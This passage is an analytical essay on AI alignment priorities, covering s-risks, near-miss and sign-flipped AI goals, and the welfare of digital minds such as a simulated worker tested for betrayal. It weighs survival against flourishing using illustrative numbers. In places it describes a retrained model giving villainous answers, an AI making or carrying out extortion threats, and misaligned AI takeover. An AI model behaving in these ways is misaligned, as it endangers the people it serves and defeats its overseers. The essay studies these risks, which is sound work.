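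A different objection is that people have never controlled the future. On the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel notes that nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery, disease and stricter hierarchies should follow. On this view, no generation really chooses what comes next as long as groups compete, so "losing control" needs a more exact meaning. It could mean that even the most powerful people would have unusually little influence over their own lives, or that people would be unusually dissatisfied with their world. It could also mean that humanity would miss a rare chance to coordinate and choose its future.

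All three could happen even if AI does roughly what its users intend. For comparison, bgarfinkel cites the Baruch Plan, a proposal to put nuclear weapons under international control. It failed because of politics, and better-designed reactors or bombs would have made little difference.

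## Can a partly aligned AI be worse than a wholly misaligned one?

Most of the futures scored so far lie between 0 and 1, with the paperclip future at or near the bottom. But a universe full of suffering would be worse than an empty one. Alignment matters more than the earlier calculations suggest if it makes such a universe less likely. But if a botched attempt makes it more likely, someone who cares a great deal about suffering might prefer an AI with no interest in minds at all.

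People who study this danger call it an s-risk, short for a risk of astronomical suffering. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) uses the term only for risks of suffering that would exceed all present suffering by several orders of magnitude, so even factory farming doesn't qualify.

### Scoring a future by its suffering

Suffering-focused views give most weight to preventing suffering. On the strictest, only suffering counts. On milder versions, happiness also counts, but either no amount of it can make up for the worst suffering, or it takes several units of happiness to outweigh one of suffering. Mild versions may be common, judging by surveys by Caviola and colleagues.

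On the strictest view, no future is better than an empty universe, so the best attainable future can't score 1 if an empty universe scores 0. For an evaluator with this view, 0 still stands for an empty universe, and −1 stands for the worst physically possible future.

Suppose she scores a paperclip future −0.001, because the AI causes some suffering while it builds its factories. She thinks a human-directed future has a 90% chance of scoring −0.0005, since most people would rather avoid suffering, and a 10% chance of scoring −0.1, if something goes badly wrong. The mean score of the human-directed future is 0.9 × (−0.0005) + 0.1 × (−0.1), or about −0.010. That is about ten times as bad as the paperclip future, even though she thinks the human-directed future has a 90% chance of being better.

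With even odds of alignment, learning whether AI is aligned would remove only about 5% of her uncertainty. The loss claim fails too, because by her standard misalignment is a gain. However, these numbers are invented, and changing any one of several inputs reverses her ranking:

| Change to the inputs | Human-directed future | Paperclip future |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.0105 | −0.0010 |
| The bad human-directed outcome has a 0.4% chance | −0.0009 | −0.0010 |
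| The bad human-directed outcome scores −0.005 | −0.00095 | −0.0010 |
| Misaligned AI also has a 10% chance of scoring −0.1 | −0.0105 | −0.0109 |

The break-even chance of the bad human-directed outcome is about 0.5%, and nobody can estimate the actual chance accurately enough to say whether it is higher or lower. The last row matters most for the argument because it shows that she should prefer alignment after all if a misaligned AI is as likely as people are to produce something terrible.

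Giving happiness some weight also reverses the ranking. If the human-directed future usually scores more than 0.01 on balance, where 1 is the best attainable, it has a higher mean score than the paperclip future, even with the original 10% chance of disaster.

### How a small mistake could fill the universe with misery

The near-miss argument holds that a partly aligned AI could be worse than a wholly misaligned one. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to create unhappy creatures for their own sake, but one whose goal is to make happy creatures will create creatures, and whether they are happy depends on how well it understands happiness. Gloor (2016) sets out the argument in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing s-risks. He credits the central idea to Brian Tomasik.

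In Gloor's example, careful developers give an AI a goal that refers to sentient beings and to conditions meant to be good for them. A programming mistake or an unforeseen loophole makes the conditions bad for them, and the AI tries to fill as much of the universe as it can with these beings. Their minds might differ only slightly from healthy human ones but suffer from severe depression or anxiety. Gloor also worries about an AI that cares about minds in the right way but reasons badly about probability or how to make decisions, and so acts in ways nobody predicted.

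A more extreme near miss would reverse the goal. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk that an AI produces an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that contains an exact representation of our true values, though its makers aren't sure they have aligned it with those values. If an error flipped the sign of that representation, the AI would pursue whatever our values rank lowest, and a more accurate representation would make the result worse. Yudkowsky advises keeping an AI's design far from any design that could do this.

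People sometimes make errors of this kind in writing. In 2016 John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fake security warning. An aide asked the campaign's technical staff about it, and one of them replied that it was "a legitimate email" and that Podesta should change his password. The staff member later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The attackers got into the account. A correct reply would have prevented this, and gibberish probably would have too.

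A literal sign flip is unlikely, because engineers can guard against it with error-correcting memory and independent checks. But training can also reverse a model's character without a sign error. After Betley and colleagues retrained GPT-4o, it gave villainous answers that were close to the opposite of what its developers had wanted. That is a reason to take reversals seriously, though the model gave such answers only some of the time and had no power to act on them.

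An AI that creates depressed minds is probably a more realistic near miss than one with a reversed goal. It would also produce far less suffering per unit of energy, because it wouldn't be trying to make those minds suffer.

### Why values about suffering are especially exposed

If an AI's goal is to make more of something rare, reversing that goal by mistake does little harm. Hardly any future contains many paperclips, so an AI that minimised them by mistake would destroy only a few. A reversal can do far more harm if the goal is to reduce something, such as suffering. Suppose a typical future contains a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that minimises suffering can then remove at most that millionth, while one that maximises it by mistake adds nearly a million times as much. If the chance of a reversal is more than about one in a million, giving an AI the goal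 of minimising suffering does more harm than good in expectation.

The sum assumes that the AI's makers represent suffering explicitly in its goal and that a reversal would be complete. It doesn't follow that people should care less about suffering, because someone has to care about it to look for ways to prevent these errors.

A different moral theory wouldn't reliably avoid the problem either. Negative and classical utilitarians agree about the worst possible future, so reversing either goal gives the same result. A goal that counted only happiness would be safer if reversed. But it would be more dangerous than negative utilitarianism if the likely error were to build unhappy minds by accident, because an AI that aimed only to reduce suffering wouldn't be trying to fill the universe with minds.

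The chance of a near miss may rise and then fall as developers get better at alignment. It is close to zero if nobody tries to give AI human values, and zero if everybody succeeds perfectly. The next table uses invented probabilities to show what this could mean for two evaluators. One focuses on suffering and scores aligned, near-miss and paperclip futures at −0.0005, −0.1 and −0.001. The other has ordinary values and scores them at 0.8, −0.5 and 0.

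| Success at alignment | Aligned | Near miss | Paperclips | Mean, suffering-focused | Mean, ordinary values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | −0.0010 | 0 |
| Partial | 30% | 20% | 50% | −0.0207 | 0.14 |
| High | 90% | 2% | 8% | −0.0025 | 0.71 |
| Almost complete | 99% | 0.2% | 0.8% | −0.0007 | 0.79 |

For the person with ordinary values, every step toward alignment is an improvement. For the suffering-focused evaluator, partial success is about twenty times as bad as none, and only near-complete success is better than never having tried. But once developers have reached partial success, she also wants them to continue. Nobody knows how bad the worst level of partial alignment would be, or whether current research has passed it.

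### Shared values widen the range in both directions

Soares makes a similar point about aliens in the 2022 essay that sorts futures into bins. Aliens who evolved as we did would probably share more of our values than a misaligned AI would. That makes them more likely to produce things we care about, but also the opposite of those things, so he expects both the best and the worst non-human futures to come from conscious aliens. He places paperclips and similar outcomes in between. He tentatively guesses that this overlap in values makes the average alien future better than the average future with a misaligned AI.

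He also thinks that extreme dystopias are very unlikely, and gives futures about as bad as physically possible a probability of roughly 0% in every scenario he considers. He says an alien civilisation could easily be worse than nothing without being anywhere near the exact opposite of what we want. That seems right, since hardly anything evolves to make other beings suffer as much as possible. But a probability small enough to round to 0% could still matter here. A 1 in 2,000 chance of the worst possible future would be enough to make the suffering-focused evaluator prefer paperclips to a human-directed future that otherwise scores −0.0005.

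### Suffering in futures where alignment works

In a near miss, the AI does something its makers didn't want. People could also cause enormous suffering with an AI that does exactly what they ask, and digital workers are perhaps the most likely victims.

Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if AI systems have interests, aligning them could easily wrong them. They describe Emma, a simulated human brain that a fictional company develops from scans of thousands of volunteers. The company puts her in false situations, including staged escapes into the real world, to see whether she would betray humanity. When she makes a choice it doesn't like, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It induces stress or fear whenever she has a forbidden thought, until she stops having it. It also checks that she stays loyal through betrayal and bereavement.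 She is most productive at office work when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday, so the company keeps returning her to that state.

Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this story, including destruction, deception, brainwashing, confinement and unpaid work. They argue that several of these practices are standard safety measures and would be hard to give up without making the system more dangerous. They don't predict that real systems will go through what Emma does, or claim that ethical alignment is impossible. The obvious remedies have flaws. A company could design Emma to consent, but she couldn't have consented to being designed that way. It could try to remove her capacity to suffer, but its commercial incentive is only to stop her from appearing to suffer.

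They add that even a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a person's would require a justification. Her copies go through about ten billion subjective years in the final stage of testing, so a 1% chance means an expected 100 million years of human-like experience. Still, all living people together experience ten billion years in just fifteen months or so. If Emma were conscious, testing alone would be a terrible wrong, but it would become an s-risk only if people went on to run vastly more copies. They would have a reason to do so, because copies are cheap labour.

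People can disagree about how bad such an economy would be. If engineers made digital workers who enjoyed filing tax returns, someone with the strictest suffering-focused view would not object, but Bradley and Saad would, because the workers never freely agreed to the arrangement.

*The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that aligning AI with society's present values could make society's neglect of suffering permanent. For instance, an AI that shared most people's attitude to nature might help them spread wild animals to other planets. Baumann calls this an incidental s-risk because nobody would be trying to cause the animals' suffering. An AI that valued only paperclips would have no reason to preserve wildlife on Earth or spread it elsewhere.

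Some people want others to suffer. Gloor imagines developers who use a controlled AI to punish members of a group they hate, and other developers who give every living person a planet or galaxy with no rules about what happens there. If one in 10,000 of eight billion owners were a sadist, 800,000 sadists would each own a planet or galaxy.

An AI that cares about minds could be extorted with threats to harm them, the kind of threats that can also spoil moral trade. An extortionist would get little from a paperclip maximiser by threatening to torture someone. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* therefore treats two tasks as part of reducing s-risks: removing other agents' reasons to make such threats against an AI, and making sure the AI doesn't make or carry out such threats itself. If a single AI controlled everything within reach, there might be nobody to threaten it, but there would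 also be nobody to correct its mistakes.

### An indifferent AI isn't safe either

The case for preferring a paperclip AI to a partly aligned one depends on the paperclip AI causing little suffering, and Gloor gives three reasons to doubt that it would. It might use large numbers of worker programs that can suffer. To estimate how common aliens are and what they want, it might simulate evolution on many planets in enough detail for the simulated animals to feel pain. And it might fight other AIs. The suffering would be a by-product in each case, but an AI with no preference against suffering would accept it for the slightest advantage.

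How much of this happens could depend on what the AI wants. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible makes fewer of them whenever it uses energy for something else, so it has a reason to run few simulations. An AI that wants only to protect a single paperclip needs very few resources to do so, and could use the rest to study every conceivable danger to it. Gloor suspects that an AI trained to value its own reward signal would behave like the paperclip protector. If so, some wholly misaligned AIs would be much worse than the standard example of a paperclip maximizer suggests, though he acknowledges that protectors might be easier to bargain with.

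Soares would expect less suffering here. He gives about a 90% chance that, out of hundreds of unrelated misaligned superintelligences, fewer than 1% would be conscious. On that estimate, the AIs themselves are unlikely to suffer, but an unconscious AI could still run simulations containing conscious creatures.

A partly aligned AI might even prevent the worst suffering. An AI that had absorbed most of human morality but was bad at building minds could still refuse to simulate torture, whereas one that only maximized paperclips would have no objection. A partly aligned AI might also misunderstand what makes something conscious, and so create far fewer conscious minds than an aligned one.

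### Would compassion and trade be enough?

Few people want suffering for its own sake, and aligned AI would give them many chances to avoid it with little sacrifice. If a painless worker program needed 1% more energy than one that suffers, an indifferent AI would choose the one that suffers, while people with only a mild dislike of cruelty might choose the painless one. Economic competition could weaken that preference, as factory farming shows, but a 1% energy saving may hardly matter to people who have the resources of other stars.

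Trade could also help, because suffering-focused evaluators mostly want others to change their methods and don't need galaxies of their own. Gloor considers an AI that wants to create as many happy simulations as possible but cooperates with people who want to reduce suffering. He thinks it might eliminate most of the suffering it causes while giving up no more than about 15% of the happiness. The figure is a guess, but both sides would find such a bargain attractive. Trade would do less to restrain sadists, because they would have to give up the suffering they want.

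*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that many value systems share an interest in preventing s-risks and that a superintelligence could help. If so, the suffering-focused evaluator's 10% estimate for a terrible human-directed future is probably too high, but it is much less clear whether the true chance is below her threshold of 0.5%.

A commenter on *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, evidently Gloor because he describes the 2016 fail-safe proposals as his own, argues that the worst failures would not arise if nobody had ever tried to align AI. The respondent doubts this, because a completely misaligned AI could cause suffering as a side effect or fight AIs that other people had aligned. The respondent adds that even if the claim were true, developers are already trying to align AI, and further work might make a near miss more or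 less likely.

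## Should someone who accepts these doubts work less on alignment?

Someone who thinks alignment explains little of their uncertainty about the future can still have good reason to work on it, because the choice depends on how much value their work would add. MacAskill makes a case for working on something else. In his model, the expected value of the future is the product of two numbers. Surviving (S) is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether from extinction or from takeover by an AI that produces almost nothing of value. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if people avoid that loss, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

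MacAskill illustrates the model with S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, which are close to his own views. The expected value is then 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making flourishing perfect would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as eliminating all risk to survival.

The comparison comes out differently for the two evaluators used in the earlier calculations, if S is the chance of alignment and misaligned futures count as worthless:

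| Evaluator | S | F | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's illustration | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary values | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Total utilitarian | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.475 |

The person with ordinary values can set MacAskill's argument aside, because she already expects aligned futures to be good. Raising F by one percentage point is worth more than raising S by one point whenever S is larger than F, so the argument doesn't require much optimism about survival. In the discussion under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a reader who works on alignment objected that nobody who looks at the problem in detail can put the risk of disaster below 10%. After learning that the argument doesn't need the risk to be that low, the reader agreed that people should "tilt a little" towards flourishing.

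### How hard is it to improve the futures people survive into?

Nobody can make flourishing perfect, so the gain of 0.72 is a ceiling. To compare real projects, effective altruists usually look at a problem's scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little work others are doing) and tractability (how much progress more work would bring). Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) roughly estimates that non-flourishing is about 100 times greater in scale than non-survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable.

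Multiplying even the least favourable of these estimates makes flourishing work at least ten times as valuable as survival work. Yet the essay concludes only that the two are "at least in the same ballpark". MacAskill is similarly cautious in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, where he calls tractability the strongest argument against his view and the reason he isn't confident that flourishing should come first. I think this caution is right, since a factor of ten is small compared with the likely errors in guesses like these.

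The estimate of neglectedness depends on how much people want to live. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, so Americans should collectively be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills them all. Hardly anyone would pay to make sure that people use distant galaxies well. But some readers doubted that the wish to live will lead to enough spending on safety, in which case alignment would stay neglected. Ageing eventually kills most people, yet people spend more on local sports teams than on research to prevent it. AI developers also face a tragedy of the commons, because a developer that holds back can't stop the others from going ahead.

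Flourishing work is probably harder than alignment work, partly because a single company can fund alignment research, while rights for digital minds or rules for settling space require laws and perhaps treaties. People alive now may also oppose changes that would leave them worse off. Some of the decisions are far off, so early work may prove irrelevant, and AI may later do much of it better. New fields take years to produce results, which is why Forethought considers these areas more promising if AGI is at least three years away.

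The main reason for optimism is that alignment once looked intractable too. A decade ago there were almost no alignment organisations to work for or donate to, and now there are dozens. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether anyone is safer as a result. That is a fair question, because this growth is evidence that people can build a field, but not that the field has reduced the risk.

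### Does alignment bring most of the flourishing with it?

The model is misleading if S and F rise and fall together. The reader who agreed to tilt towards flourishing also thought that aligning AGI was the crux for both. If work that raises S also raised F, even slightly, that would matter a lot. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, raising S by one percentage point adds 0.001 to expected value. If the same project also raised F by an eighth of a percentage point, its total contribution would be about twice as large.

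Side benefits of that size are plausible. Methods for giving an AI a chosen goal are useful to anyone who wants to give it a good one, and honest AI advisers could help people reflect. MacAskill counts giving AI "good, reflective values" as work on flourishing, so research on value alignment counts toward both sides of his comparison. Intent alignment is less certain to raise F, since it would help a would-be dictator as much as anyone.

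Some people go further and expect aligned AI to lead almost automatically to a wonderful future. They disagree with MacAskill about the size of F. If F is 0.9 and S is 0.8, raising S to 1 adds 0.18 to the expected value of the future, while raising F to 1 adds only 0.08, so alignment should come first. Their disagreement with him is over the arguments about fragile value, convergence and trade.

The product model multiplies any gain in F by S, so it already allows for another possible objection, that alignment has to come first because nothing else helps without it. If S were only 0.05 and F were 0.1, raising S by a percentage point would be worth twice as much as raising F by one. At MacAskill's numbers it is worth an eighth as much, even though survival is just as necessary.

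A better reason for putting alignment first is that aligned AI may be much better than people at moral philosophy and at designing institutions, in which case little would be lost by leaving those subjects until it exists. But this argument doesn't apply to choices that people make before then, such as who controls the first AGI and which values its developers train into it.

Some links between S and F weaken the case for alignment work. A world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways, so its future may be poor even after someone saves it. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe 2% if it is well run, while F is 1% and the risk 38% if it is badly run. F averages 10%. But if someone's work prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run,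 and the expected value of F drops to 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is therefore worth about a fifth of what it would be if the expected value of F were still 10%.

Improving how well the future goes if we survive (F) could also lower our chance of surviving (S). A commenter pointed out that competition between scientists, companies and countries has produced much of human progress but also drives the risk from AI. A world under one power might therefore be more likely to survive but less likely to flourish.

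Another reason to favour alignment over other work on survival is that a misaligned AI could spread through space and take resources that other civilisations would have used. If a pandemic killed everyone, another species on Earth might eventually build a civilisation, which Forethought thinks is more likely than not. There is also a roughly even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. For anyone who expects those civilisations to do some good, an AI takeover is therefore worse than a pandemic that kills the same number of people.

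### Keeping later choices open

People who disagree about the best future can still agree that it would be unwise to settle the matter now. MacAskill writes that we should assume we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He thinks viatopia would probably have very little existential risk, many moral views, many possible futures still open, and careful ways of making major decisions.

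A misaligned AI with fixed aims would end the chance of reaching such a state. Alignment therefore has option value, because it lets people choose later with better information. Suppose a utilitarian believes that one of two uses for the stars is worth 1 and the other is worth nothing, and thinks each is equally likely to be the valuable one. Committing to one now is worth 0.5 to her. Waiting until people know the answer is worth 0.8 if they then have an 80% chance of acting on it, but only 0.1 if that chance is 10%.

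Aligned AI could also close off options, by helping a ruler entrench himself or helping companies claim other star systems before anyone has agreed on rules. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests ways to prevent this, including stopping autocracy after AGI, delaying decisions about space, making new global agreements explicitly temporary, and slowing the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. It warns that some of its ideas may conflict with reducing existential risk. Someone who values alignment mainly because it keeps options open has nearly as much reason to work on these proposals as on alignment itself.

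### What people with unusual values would lose

Someone whose values are rare has at least some say if people are in charge rather than AIs, even though she might expect the future to go badly by her values in either case. Moral trade could also let her get much of what she values with a small share of power. Suppose utilitarians score a future in which they have no influence at 0 and one they fully control at 1, and that with 5% of the power they can bargain for a future they score at 0.5. Going from no influence to 5% is then worth as much to them as going from 5% to complete control, so they should care more about making some compromise happen than about getting a larger share of the power.

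If a misaligned AI takes over, someone who accepts these doubts gets nothing they value unless the AI happens to share their values. The same is true of anyone with rare values, such as a member of a small religion or someone who wants other planets left untouched. But this argument is weaker if trade is less likely, and it fails if a sole ruler directs the AI.

### What if every group promoted its own values?

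Groups that each work only for their own ideal could all lose to a misaligned AI. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each group does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose ten equal groups each value an aligned future by their own share of it, which starts at 0.1. If no group works on alignment, the chance of success is 30%. Each group that works on it raises that chance by five percentage points. A group that promotes its own values instead increases its share by 0.03 at the others' expense.

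| What the groups do | Chance of alignment | Score of a group working on alignment | Score of a group promoting its values |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work on alignment | 80% | 0.080 | n/a |
| One promotes its values | 75% | 0.073 | 0.098 |
| Nine promote their values | 35% | 0.025 | 0.036 |
| All promote their values | 30% | n/a | 0.030 |

Each group gets a higher score by promoting its own values, whatever the others do, but if all ten groups do this, each gets less than half of what it could have had.

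A utilitarian might answer that the other groups have their own reasons to stay alive and will keep working on alignment if she stops. If so, she gains by promoting her values instead. But the other groups may notice and do the same. If two of them do, her score falls back to 0.080, and if three do, she is worse off than when everyone cooperated.

She has a better answer if the others offer her nothing. The example assumes that each group will get a tenth of what it wants, but she might score the future that everyone else wants at 10⁻¹⁵. In that case, she loses almost nothing if cooperation breaks down. By her own values, she should cooperate only if the others promise her something in return, such as a share of the distant galaxies. Many people would reject this reasoning because they think it is wrong to risk everyone's lives for a better bargain. But a consistent total utilitarian would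 count those lives as a small part of what is at stake.

However, she can avoid most of the conflict by promoting careful reflection rather than utilitarianism. If she is right, good reflection should lead people towards her view, and people who think she is wrong can support reflection too. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Tremlett (2025) suggested asking whether any way of improving the future has as broad moral support as preventing extinction. Better reflection seems a strong candidate, although some people would object to any process that might lead others away from their religion.

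### Acting without knowing which moral view is right

Many people find both ordinary values and utilitarianism partly convincing. They could choose between projects by averaging the two views' scores, as in the earlier example of common-sense utopia. The next table uses the earlier assumptions, with a 50% chance of alignment. The person with ordinary values scores a typical aligned future 0.8 and the utilitarian's favourite future 0.2.

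| Project | Ordinary values | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the chance of alignment by one percentage point | +0.0078 | +0.0004 |
| Raise the chance of the utilitarian's best outcome, if AI is aligned, by one percentage point | −0.0030 | +0.0050 |

Someone who gives the two views equal weight should choose alignment, which averages +0.0041, compared with +0.0010 for the second project. But this average again arbitrarily treats the two scales as equally important. If the utilitarian's scores count for more than about 2.35 times as much as the other view's, the second project has the higher average.

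Other ways of matching the scales give very different multipliers. She could stretch the utilitarian's scale until both views have the same standard deviation. That multiplies the utilitarian's scores by about 2.4, which makes the two projects almost exactly equal. She could instead count one happy life as equally important on both views. The multiplier might then be as large as 10¹⁵, and the ordinary view would hardly matter.

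She can divide her time between the projects, which avoids having to decide how the two views' units compare. If half the effort has half the effect, an equal split gains 0.0024 by ordinary values and 0.0027 by the utilitarian's. But she may be less effective at two jobs than at one.

Adding a view that gives extra weight to suffering changes the answer again. Rozendal (2019) argues in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* that the value of reducing extinction risk depends on how much confidence someone has in total utilitarianism relative to these asymmetric views. MacAskill's draft estimate is that, under moral uncertainty, suffering should get about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. He suspects that working towards very good futures is still generally a higher priority than preventing astronomical suffering, but is far from certain.

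### What else could she work on?

Forethought's suggestions include preventing a small group from seizing power, giving AI good values as well as making it accept correction, and improving decisions about space and the rights of digital minds. Much of this concerns technology that doesn't exist yet, but people can already work on smaller versions of these problems. They can study how today's chatbots affect people's reasoning, decide which values to train into current models, or help write the law on asteroid mining, which could set a precedent for other stars.

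These projects can have bad effects too. For example, humans could lose political control if they gave digital minds the vote. A commenter who raised this problem thought that preventing extinction often seems to be one of the most reliable ways to improve the future. Another replied that a world full of happy digital minds could flourish even if humans were no longer in charge.

Some of the disagreement is about labels. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues that focusing exclusively on existential risk would make sense only if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless. A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok*, which summarises the paper, suggested that most of the lasting changes MacAskill and Assadi worry about would leave the future less than a tenth as good, and so would themselves count as existential catastrophes.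 On that definition, preventing a permanent dictatorship is work on existential risk, but this doesn't make alignment any more important relative to preventing dictatorship.

Work on these alternatives has continued in 2026, though nobody seems to have measured yet how much it can achieve. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), who discloses that he now works for Forethought, takes MacAskill's side in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists new papers on the character of AI systems and on concrete projects to prepare for AGI. Forethought's likely topics for 2026, listed on its Manifund fundraising page *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*, include getting "a clearer sense of next steps" on better futures and finding out whether useful work on space governance is possible. These plans suggest that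 even the people most committed to this work don't yet know which parts of it are tractable.

For an individual, skill may matter more than any of these estimates. Suppose the average person does twice as much good per hour working on flourishing as on alignment. An alignment researcher who is five times as productive in alignment as she would be in flourishing should still stay in alignment. Forethought also says that personal fit will often decide such choices, and that its own field is so undeveloped that many people who want to contribute should first build skills or savings.
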